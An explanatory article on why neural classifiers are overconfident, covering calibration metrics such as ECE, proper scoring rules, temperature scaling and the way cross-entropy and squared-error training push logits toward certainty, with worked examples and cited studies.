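# Overconfidence in neural classifiers and the loss functions that push their predictions toward certainty

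## What a classifier's probabilities mean and how they are tested

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as X-rays into healthy and diseased. It picks a class and also gives every class a probability. A hospital might use these probabilities to send a scan to a doctor whenever the network's probability for its diagnosis is below 90%. That rule is only sensible if diagnoses given a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time, and often they are not. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that the average probability they give to their predicted classes is higher than the share of those predictions that are right.

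A classifier's probabilities come from training, which adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a loss function. This function compares each prediction with the correct label and returns a small number when the two agree. Since training does little else, the loss is a plausible cause when the probabilities are too high. Testing this requires some definitions and a way to work out which probabilities minimize a given loss.

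### From an input to a list of probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, so they are not yet probabilities. A function called softmax converts them: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. For a class i with logit zᵢ the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

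where the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, for instance, have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing by their total gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. This list, which sums to 1, is the predictive distribution. The predicted class is the one with the largest entry, and that entry (here 0.66) is the model's confidence.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. With two classes, a single difference determines both probabilities. A gap of 0.85 gives the leading class a probability of 0.70, a gap of 3 gives it 0.95, and a gap of 6 gives it 0.998. No finite gap gives exactly 1, so a loss that is lowest at certainty keeps pushing the logits apart for as long as training runs.

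Training labels are usually one-hot distributions, with probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest. This suits inputs that clearly belong to one class, but some inputs are ambiguous. Suppose a smudged image appears many times in identical copies, and its true label is class A in 70% of them and class B in 30%. Each copy is labeled (1, 0) or (0, 1), even though the correct predictive distribution is (0.7, 0.3). No classifier can be right about this image more than 70% of the time, which it achieves by always predicting A. A predicted probability of 0.70 for A is therefore correct, while 0.95 is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

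### Calibration and its usual measure

A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave the definition most later work uses: for every value p, a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p are correct. Calibration can only be tested on a group of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong. For example, ten predictions made with confidence 0.7 pass the test if seven are correct.

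Real networks rarely output the same confidence twice, so in practice researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the result:

ECE = Σ over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Here are ten invented predictions from a two-class model, whose confidence can never fall below 0.5.

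| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.55 right, 0.60 right, 0.60 wrong, 0.65 right | 0.60 | 3 of 4 = 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.85 right, 0.85 wrong, 0.90 right, 0.90 right, 0.95 wrong, 0.95 right | 0.90 | 4 of 6 = 0.67 | 0.23 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.23, or about 0.20. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE does not show the direction of the error. Here the model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one. Its average confidence is 0.78 and its accuracy is 0.70, so it is overconfident overall.

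ECE is flawed because it depends on how predictions are binned, as the same ten predictions show. When all ten share one bin, the two errors partly cancel and ECE is 0.08. It rises to 0.28 with bins 0.05 wide, which put each distinct confidence value in its own bin. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), researchers usually choose 10, 15 or 20 bins, more or less by habit. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model with zero error under one set of bins may still have a large error under another.

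Small test sets distort ECE in the other direction, by inflating it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 0.70 for every input and is tested on ten inputs. It gets exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, and otherwise its ECE is above zero. Its average ECE is 0.11, even though the model has no calibration error. With a thousand test inputs, the average drops to about 0.01. ECE figures from test sets of very different sizes are therefore hard to compare, a fault that Lane's review also lists. Giving every bin the same number of predictions helps somewhat with bins that would otherwise be nearly empty, but it doesn't solve the problem for a very small test set. This is one reason that *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), which had 24 test items per task, treated ECE as a secondary measure.

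Standard ECE also measures calibration only for the predicted class. Suppose a model reports probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes on inputs where the true frequencies are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Its ECE is zero even though the second and third probabilities are wrong. That could matter a good deal if the third class is a tumour, because the model reports only half its true frequency.

Perhaps the most awkward fault of measuring calibration alone is that a useless model can score perfectly. If 60% of a dataset belongs to one class, a model that ignores its input and always assigns that class a probability of 60% is calibrated. Calibration is worth having alongside accuracy, but assessing both together requires a different measure.

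### Losses that are lowest at the true probabilities

Two losses do most of the work in this field, both for training and for testing. Cross-entropy, also called log loss or negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class:

cross-entropy = −ln(p of the true class)

The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, is the squared distance between the predictive distribution and the one-hot label:

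Brier score = Σ over classes of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Some authors divide this sum by the number of classes, so published Brier scores can differ by that factor. Neither loss involves any bins.

Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both strictly proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the term for scores treated as rewards, but here we reverse the sign and treat them as losses, so lower is better. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever distribution Q the outcomes follow, no prediction has a lower expected loss than Q itself. It is strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected loss.

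The 70/30 input makes this easy to check. Let p be the probability a model reports for A, which leaves 1 − p for B. Seven times in ten the label is A and the cross-entropy is −ln p; three times in ten it is B and the cross-entropy is −ln(1 − p). The expected loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

Its slope is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.70 and nowhere else. For the Brier score, a label of A costs 2(1 − p)² and a label of B costs 2p², so the expected loss is

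1.4(1 − p)² + 0.6p²

with slope −2.8(1 − p) + 1.2p, again zero only at p = 0.70. Some values:

| Report for A | Expected cross-entropy | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.588 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.600 |

So when an input's label is uncertain, neither loss rewards overconfidence, but they penalise it differently. The Brier penalty for missing the true probability is 2(p − 0.7)², which is the same for p = 0.50 as for p = 0.90. For overconfidence in A, this penalty is at most 0.18, reached at p = 1. The cross-entropy penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1. A few mislabelled examples can therefore dominate an average cross-entropy, while their effect on an average Brier score is bounded.

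Many reasonable-looking scoring rules fail the test. The error rate is proper but not strictly proper. On the 70/30 input, every reported probability above 0.50 leads to the same prediction and the same 30% error rate, so accuracy doesn't distinguish 0.70 from 0.99. The linear score, which is the probability given to the true class, is not proper at all. Its expected value here is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. Gneiting and Raftery give a less obvious example, a penalty equal to the squared error of the forecast's mean plus the forecast's variance. A forecaster who expects a spread of outcomes minimizes the expected penalty by forecasting a single point at the mean of that spread.

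A proper loss also distinguishes a useful model from one that is calibrated but useless. Suppose that half of all inputs belong to each class. A model that always reports 50% is calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.50. Another model reports 80% for one class on half the inputs and 80% for the other class on the rest, and is right 80% of the time. It is also calibrated, but its expected Brier score is 0.32. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) gives the general result that the expected value of any proper loss is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. The calibration error is zero for both of these models. The refinement error measures how much uncertainty about the label remains once the model's prediction is known. Because a raw Brier score or cross-entropy combines the two errors, a model can improve its score by becoming more accurate while its calibration gets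 worse.

### Temperature scaling

Propriety concerns expected loss, but a network is trained on a finite set of examples, in which the smudged image probably appears once, with one label. Huang and colleagues cite many experiments in which networks trained on proper losses were still miscalibrated. The most common fix, temperature scaling, is applied after training and takes very little computation. It divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before softmax. Guo and colleagues made the method popular for neural networks, though Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958.

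Suppose a two-class network gives the 70/30 input logits of 3 and 0, which makes the probability of A 0.95. An engineer collects a hundred copies of the image that the network wasn't trained on and finds that seventy are A. She then picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on those copies. By the calculation above, the best probability for A is 0.70, which needs a logit gap of 0.85, so T is 3/0.85, or about 3.5. The network still predicts A and its accuracy is unchanged, because dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which is largest. Any T above 1 spreads the distribution out, bringing all classes close to equal probability when T is very large, while a T below 1 sharpens it.

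In practice, a single T is fitted to many different held-out inputs, so it is a compromise between them. If the same network also classifies an unmistakable image of class A, with logits of 6 and 0, a temperature of 3.5 lowers its probability for A from 0.998 to about 0.85, which is too low because such images are always A. The compromise often works well. On a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

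Temperature scaling can also increase overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out set, the cross-entropy keeps falling as T shrinks toward zero, so the rescaled model ends up completely certain of every prediction. With a small held-out set, the network may have avoided mistakes by luck, and that certainty is then unjustified. The simplest remedy they propose is to forbid temperatures below 1.

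Fitting one extra number with the same loss as the network can improve the network's probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro's tentative explanation is that a large network can overfit its training examples, while a single parameter hardly can. They add that theoretical work on large models suggests the explanation is more complicated.

### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

Everything so far assumes that test inputs resemble the training data. When they do not, it matters whether they still have a correct label.

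Under dataset shift, the inputs change between training and use while the classes stay the same. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied cases such as breast X-rays from a different scanner and tissue slides prepared with a different staining protocol. A radiologist can still label an image from the new scanner, so accuracy, ECE and the Brier score keep their meaning, and anyone with labels can measure how overconfident the network has become.

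An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the training classes. If a network that sorts breast X-rays by density is given a photograph of gravel, softmax will still divide a total probability of 1 among the density classes, although none of them is right. There is no frequency for the probabilities to match, so calibration in the sense defined above does not apply. If every such prediction were counted as an error, the only calibrated confidence would be zero, which softmax cannot produce because its largest probability among K classes is always at least 1/K.

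Researchers therefore ask a weaker question, whether confidence is lower on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. They mix the two kinds, flag every input whose confidence falls below some threshold, and move the threshold through its whole range. Two summary figures are common:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, plots the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input has higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.
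- AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, plots precision (the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD) against recall (the share of all OOD inputs that get flagged). Its maximum is also 1, but its chance level depends on the mixture: if one input in ten is OOD, random flagging gives about 0.1. Some papers treat the familiar inputs as the class to detect, which changes the figure.

AUROC and AUPR depend only on the order of the confidences. For example, suppose a two-class network assigns a confidence of 0.99 to each of ten familiar inputs, classifying six correctly, and 0.95 to each of ten OOD inputs. Every familiar input ranks above every OOD input, so AUROC and AUPR are both 1. Yet the ECE on the familiar inputs is 0.39, and the network assigns 95% confidence to inputs that belong to neither of its classes. Applying a temperature of 11.3 lowers the confidences to 0.60 and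 0.56 and reduces the ECE to zero, but the AUROC is still 1. In a study of language models that grade other models' answers, Afrin and Shihab state the general rule that no strictly increasing rescaling of the scores can change the AUROC, so a good ranking is compatible with excellent or terrible calibration.

The reverse failure is also possible. If a network assigns a confidence of 0.70 to every input, including unfamiliar ones such as gravel, and classifies 70% of the familiar inputs correctly, its ECE on the familiar inputs is zero. Its AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs is only 0.5.

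## Cross-entropy training of image classifiers

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training image classifiers. It is strictly proper, so its expected value on the 70/30 image is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.70. Even so, the best-known evidence that neural networks are overconfident comes from image classifiers trained with it.

### The 2017 measurements

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that small neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues tested the much larger networks in use by 2017 and found that they were poorly calibrated.

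They trained networks on six image datasets and four sets of documents, following the recipe published with each network design. Each dataset had three parts. CIFAR-100, for example, is a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and they used 45,000 of its images for training, 5,000 for fitting the temperature and 10,000 for measuring ECE, with 15 bins. These are some of the image results, in addition to the 110-layer network described earlier:

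| Dataset | Network | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 15.0% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Street View house numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.4% | 0.2% |

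LeNet, a 1998 design, had an average confidence on CIFAR-100 close to its accuracy. The Wide ResNet had an average confidence of 87% but an accuracy of only 72% (quoted in Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021, *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*). This 15-point gap equals the network's ECE, which is possible only if its confidence exceeded its accuracy in nearly every bin. The house-number network was right 98% of the time, which left it little room to be overconfident.

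When Guo and colleagues replaced the single temperature with a separate scaling factor for each class, the fitted factors came out nearly equal. A correction with a full matrix of parameters overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised the 110-layer network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 25.5%. Most of the miscalibration therefore came from logits that were too large by roughly the same factor everywhere.

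Expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 rose as the networks got deeper or wider, and when they used batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals between layers to make training easier. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, reduced ECE, and it kept doing so at strengths well beyond the one that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues said they could not claim any of these factors as a cause. But they found it suggestive that, late in the training of a 110-layer network, its cross-entropy on test images got worse while its error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%.

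### One label for each image

A strictly proper loss guarantees only that the true probabilities minimize the expected loss, while training uses a finite set of labeled images. If that set contained ten identical copies of the smudged image, seven labeled A and three labeled B, the training loss on those copies would still be lowest when the network gave A a probability of 0.70, because a network has to give identical inputs the same probabilities.

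Real photographs rarely have identical copies. If the smudged image appears only once, with the label A, its loss is −ln p, which keeps falling until p = 1. If its label is B, the loss is lowest at p = 0, so the minimum is not at 0.70 with either label.

A small network may still end up near the right answer. It can't distinguish between similar smudged images, so it has to give them all about the same probabilities. If seven of these images are labeled A and three are labeled B, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probability of A is 0.70. A large network can instead use incidental details, such as a few stray pixels, to fit each label separately.

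What happens next follows from the slope of the loss. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a class's logit is

pᵢ − yᵢ

with pᵢ and yᵢ as in the Brier score. For an image labeled A, the slope for A's logit is p − 1. This is negative for every p below 1, so raising the logit always lowers the loss. The table follows one training copy labeled A as the gap between its two logits grows. The last column gives the expected loss on new copies, of which 70% are A.

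| Logit gap | Probability of A | p − y for A | Loss on the training copy | Expected loss on new copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.356 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0.127 | 0.727 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 | 0.018 | 1.218 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 | 0.0003 | 2.400 |

The training loss can keep falling while the loss on new images rises, even if the network learns nothing new. Once the correct class has the largest logit on every training image, doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles all the logits and lowers the loss on each one of those images.

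At this stage, the network is well calibrated on its training images, since it is almost 100% confident and 100% correct. It is overconfident only on new images, where its accuracy drops but its confidence stays high.

Collecting more labels for each image would help if the dataset kept the split between them. Suppose ten people label the smudged image and seven choose A. If the dataset records the vote as (0.7, 0.3), the loss on a single copy becomes −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), its slope with respect to A's logit becomes p − 0.7, and the logits stop growing when p reaches 0.7. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, every copy is labeled A and the loss is lowest at p = 1, even with unlimited data. A test set labeled by majority vote would not reveal the problem, because it would count a confidence of 1 on this image as correct.

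### How fast the logits grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the speed of this growth for linear classifiers, whose logits are weighted sums of the input values. They assumed that the training data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. They also assumed plain gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step down the slope of the loss, with no weight decay. After t steps the weights are

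w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

Here ŵ is a fixed set of weights whose boundary between the classes lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The direction of the weights converges, their size grows without limit as log t, and the training loss falls roughly as 1/t.

The growth is logarithmic because the slope shrinks as the logit gap g widens. When g is large, the slope is close to −e^(−g), so each step adds an amount proportional to e^(−g) to the gap, which therefore grows as ln t, where t is the number of steps. Reaching a gap of 8 takes about e⁴, or 55, times as many steps as reaching a gap of 4, and reaching 12 takes about 55 times as many again. In practice, the size of the logits when training stops matters more than the fact that they would grow forever.

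The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed. To see whether ordinary networks behave similarly, Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the training data (epochs).

| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
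|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

On the validation images, which were not used to fit the weights, the number of mistakes falls but the loss rises, as Guo and colleagues also found. As the logits grow, the loss on the remaining mistakes becomes extremely large. If the correct predictions contribute almost nothing to the final validation loss, the average loss per mistake is 1.18/0.089, or about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the true class.

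Soudry and colleagues advise practitioners to decide when to stop training by validation error, because validation loss can rise while the classifier is still improving. Following this advice helps accuracy but makes the probabilities worse. Stopping at epoch 50 would have kept the loss lower, but with an error rate of 12.4% instead of 8.9%. Temperature scaling largely avoids this choice because it softens the probabilities without adding mistakes.

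### The same loss under different optimizers

The optimizer, the rule that uses slopes to update the weights, also affects how overconfident a network becomes. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain cross-entropy and four optimizers. They tuned the step size separately for each optimizer and allowed 10,000 steps.

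| Optimizer | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SGD (gradient descent on small random batches) | 75.2% | 8.1% |
| Muon (evens out the size of updates in different directions) | 80.3% | 6.5% |
| AdamW (adapts the step size for each weight) | 80.7% | 6.1% |
| SAM (looks for weights whose neighbors also have low loss) | 85.0% | 2.0% |

With the same loss, network and data, ECE varied by a factor of four across optimizers. The network trained with SAM was also the most accurate, so its lower ECE may come partly from making fewer mistakes. But Muon and AdamW reached almost the same accuracy as each other, and both had about three times SAM's ECE. These differences are hard to explain by the loss function alone.

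Morosini and colleagues also tracked a smaller network's sharpness throughout training, meaning how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. On the training images, ECE and sharpness rose and fell together, with an average correlation between 0.63 and 0.92 depending on the optimizer. On test images, the correlation was above 0.95 for SGD, SAM and ordinary gradient descent, but only 0.15 for AdamW and slightly negative for Muon. Low sharpness therefore doesn't reliably indicate good calibration on new images.

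They explain the link on the training set by the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. Let K be the number of classes and Q the average of e^(−margin) over the training images. They prove that once the network classifies every training image correctly,

Q/K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1)Q

and that Q also limits the sharpness, provided that small changes in the weights cannot move the logits too much. With two classes and a margin of 4 on every image, Q is 0.018, and with a margin of 8 it is 0.0003. So the growth in logits that makes a network overconfident on new images also drives its training ECE toward zero. Muon was the extreme case in their experiments. It produced unusually large margins and almost no training ECE, but its test ECE stayed high.

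CalMO, a proposed remedy, keeps cross-entropy and adds two penalties. One discourages the predictions from changing when an attacker alters the pixels slightly, and the other discourages the margin from changing quickly as the pixels vary. With Muon, CalMO lowered test ECE from 6.5% to 1.9% and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.7%. With SAM, it lowered ECE only from 2.0% to 1.7%. These comparisons are with plain cross-entropy, not with temperature scaling, which takes much less computation.

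### Overconfidence without memorization

Bai and colleagues proved that overconfidence also occurs in a model with far fewer weights than training examples, so having enough weights to fit every training label cannot be its only cause.

Their model is logistic regression, the simplest classifier trained with cross-entropy. It multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds up the results to get one logit, and converts that logit z to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). They made the conditions as favorable as they could:

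- The labels really do come from a logistic model with some true weights, so a perfect answer exists.
- The features are independent and normally distributed.
- The number of examples, n, is much larger than d.

They used no weight decay, and studied the limit in which n and d both grow while d/n approaches a small constant. Under these conditions the fitted model is overconfident at every reported probability p between 0.5 and 1. The true frequency falls short of p by about

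C × d/n

where C is a positive number that depends on p and on the size of the true weights. With 100 features, going from 2,000 to 4,000 examples would therefore roughly halve the error.

The overconfidence has two sources, because chance patterns in the labels make the fitted weights too large and also point them in a slightly wrong direction. Let L be the length of the true weight vector, L′ the length of the fitted one and θ the angle between them. When the model reports a logit of z, the true frequency is the average, over a standard normal variable Z, of

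σ( (L/L′) × cos θ × z + L × sin θ × Z )

For example, with the invented values L = 1, L′ = 1.2 and cos θ = 0.9, the first term shrinks the logit of a reported probability of 0.80 from 1.39 to 1.04, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74. The second term adds random variation around 1.04. The sigmoid flattens as it approaches 1, so an upward shift raises the probability less than an equal downward shift lowers it. The average therefore drops to 0.73, and the model is overconfident by 7 percentage points even though it has memorized nothing.

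Simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples closely matched the theory. Bai and colleagues also fitted a logistic model to 25,000 photographs, each described by 3,072 numbers, from five CIFAR-10 classes, and it was overconfident too. They then tested whether this happened because real photographs don't follow a logistic model. When they replaced the real labels with labels drawn at random from the fitted model's own probabilities, so that a logistic model was exactly right, the overconfidence got worse.

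Even here, a model need not be overconfident. Bai and colleagues built a replacement for the sigmoid that made the model underconfident, though only for reported probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. Weight decay also generally reduces calibration error, as long as it shortens the fitted weight vector without turning it much further from the true direction.

The theorem shows that memorization isn't necessary for overconfidence, but it doesn't estimate how much of the Wide ResNet's 15-point gap has a cause other than memorization. The ratio d/n is simple to define for logistic regression, but it has no obvious equivalent for a deep network that fits its training set perfectly.

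### When minimizing a proper loss does give calibration

More data would shrink the error that Bai and colleagues describe, but even unlimited data would not guarantee calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show this with a simple example in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Half the inputs belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, while the other half belong to class 1 and are spread between −1 and 3 in the same way. An input below −1 is certainly class 0, an input above 1 is certainly class 1, and anything in between is equally likely to be either.

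The ideal classifier would assign class 1 a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the input. Logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest expected cross-entropy reaches about 0.81 at an input of 1. The model is badly overconfident just below that input, where the true probability is 0.5, and underconfident just above it, where the true probability is 1. A model that output 0.5 for every input would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher cross-entropy.

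The S-curve's loss would fall if someone adjusted its reports afterward, pulling the middle ones toward 0.5 and pushing the outer ones toward 0 and 1. Błasiok and colleagues prove that this is the general test for two-class problems: a model is close to calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its reported probabilities would lower its expected loss by much. An adjustment counts as simple if the amount it adds to a report changes no faster than the report itself. Let G be the largest reduction in expected squared error that such an adjustment can achieve, and let E be the smooth calibration error, a measure that needs no bins and is zero only under perfect calibration. Then

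E² ≤ G ≤ 2E

If no simple adjustment to the predicted probabilities can lower the squared error by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. If the calibration error is 0.05, some simple adjustment must lower the squared error by at least 0.0025. A similar result holds for cross-entropy, with adjustments to the logits instead of the probabilities.

This condition is much easier to meet than finding the true probabilities. The model in the example that always outputs 0.5 meets it without using the input. Deep networks may often meet it too, because a few extra layers can carry out a simple adjustment, and training would probably have found any adjustment that noticeably lowered the loss. Logistic regression has no extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues present this part of their argument as intuition, not as a theorem about how networks train.

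The expected loss in the theorem is the loss on new inputs. A network that fits a small training set perfectly has almost no training loss left, but adjusting its probabilities may still greatly reduce its loss on new images. This was true of the networks Guo and colleagues tested in 2017, since temperature scaling removed most of their calibration error by changing one number. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that newer networks are better calibrated because they train on datasets so large that the training loss nearly equals the loss on new inputs.

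### Newer image classifiers

Newer networks turned out to be better calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and related test sets. The best combined high accuracy with low ECE, especially the Vision Transformer (ViT), which adapts a network design first made for language, and MLP-Mixer, which is built from simple fully connected layers. Neither relies on convolutions. Both remained better calibrated than older designs after temperature scaling, so a better overall scale for the logits does not fully explain their advantage.

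Within most families, larger networks were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, as in 2017. In one pair of ViTs, the larger network had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, while the smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%. Most of the networks were still slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. The clearest exception was the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, which was underconfident and was the only one trained with softened labels.

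The amount of data explains these improvements less well than Błasiok and colleagues' account would suggest. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Scaling removes general overconfidence, so these figures alone might hide a benefit from more data, but dataset size had no consistent effect on the unscaled results either. Longer pretraining made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

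Large datasets may still help. All the versions finished their training on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images, and overfitting at that stage could have canceled out any benefit from the larger datasets. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture matters most, though they did not isolate which part is responsible.

When differences are this small, the choice of bins for ECE can change the ranking. Among versions of the same convolutional design, the more accurate networks looked better calibrated with one number of bins and worse calibrated with another. The comparison between families was more stable, because the best ViT and MLP-Mixer networks also did well on the Brier score and cross-entropy.

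Small differences in expected calibration error (ECE) may not matter much in practice. Minderer and colleagues considered a system that can decline to classify an image for a fixed penalty. They compared a network whose error rate was 8 percentage points lower with one whose ECE was 0.9 points lower. Whatever fixed penalty they tried, the more accurate network had the lower total penalty, as long as the system declined no more than about 70% of the images.

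The survey is five years old and includes none of the image models released since. The 2026 results from Morosini and colleagues are recent but come from small networks. Together, the two sources suggest that severe overconfidence is no longer typical of large, well-trained image classifiers, although it still appears readily when a network trains on a small dataset with an unfavorable optimizer. An engineer who trains a new classifier with cross-entropy should expect at least slight overconfidence and measure it on held-out images before relying on its probabilities.

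## Squared-error training

Squared error is the main alternative to cross-entropy for training classifiers, but the name covers two practices. Some researchers apply it to the softmax probabilities, which makes the training loss the Brier score. Others remove softmax and apply it to the network's raw outputs, which would otherwise be its logits. Results for one practice don't necessarily hold for the other.

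### Squared error on softmax probabilities

With softmax in place, a single training copy of the smudged image labeled A still has its lowest loss at p = 1, which needs an infinite logit gap. The difference from cross-entropy lies in how strongly the loss pushes toward that point. For two classes, the loss on this copy is 2(1 − p)². Its slope with respect to p is −4(1 − p), and p changes with the logit gap at a rate of p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the slope with respect to the gap:

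squared error: −4p(1 − p)²

cross-entropy: −(1 − p)

The squared-error slope is the cross-entropy slope times 4p(1 − p), a factor that equals 1 at p = 0.5 and is smaller everywhere else.

| Probability of the correct class | Size of cross-entropy slope | Size of squared-error slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000004 |

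Squared error pushes predictions toward certainty about 25 times more weakly than cross-entropy at p = 0.99, and about 250 times more weakly at 0.999, so the logits grow much more slowly. In the simplified setting where the logit gap grows as ln t under cross-entropy, it grows as half of ln t under squared error. Widening the gap from 4 to 8 then multiplies the number of steps by about 3,000, compared with 55 for cross-entropy. An optimizer such as AdamW, which takes relatively larger steps where gradients are small, may undo part of this difference.

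The drawback is that the network also learns slowly from its confident mistakes. When it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.01, the squared-error slope is 25 times smaller than the cross-entropy slope. The problem is worse with many classes. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) derives the corresponding factor for K classes as

K/(K − 1) × p(1 − p)

which for two classes is half the factor above, a difference that comes from the scaling of the loss. If every class starts with a probability of 1/K, this factor equals 1/K. With 1,000 classes, the initial slope is therefore a thousand times smaller than under cross-entropy.

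### Squared error on raw outputs

Squared-error training without softmax pulls the output for the correct class toward 1 and the other outputs toward 0. A network can reach these targets with finite weights. If the output for the correct class overshoots to 1.2, it adds (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04 to the loss, and gradient descent pushes it back down. Squared error therefore does not drive the outputs to keep growing the way cross-entropy drives logits.

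Over many copies of the 70/30 image, the expected loss is lowest when the raw outputs equal the true probabilities, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, as with the Brier score. However, a network that memorizes one copy labeled A outputs exactly (1, 0), because squared error on that copy is lowest at certainty. The loss doesn't push the outputs beyond those values.

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the accuracy of networks trained with each loss on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, averaging five runs of each. For squared error, they kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, except the learning rate. They also removed softmax because it seemed to hinder training, as the small slopes above would suggest.

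Squared error matched or beat cross-entropy on 22 of the 28 tasks. Its advantage was clearest in language (12 of 14 tasks) and speech (7 of 8). On audiobook recordings, for instance, it lowered one network's word error rate from 10.6% to 9.8%. Vision results were mostly close, but an EfficientNet's accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 77.0% to 74.6%.

Hui and Belkin had to rescale the loss on most tasks with 42 or more classes to speed up training. They raised the target for the correct class from 1 to a larger number M and, in some cases, multiplied that class's error by a constant k. For ImageNet they used M = 30 and k = 15. They left calibration out of the study, arguing that networks trained with cross-entropy don't give reliable probabilities either.

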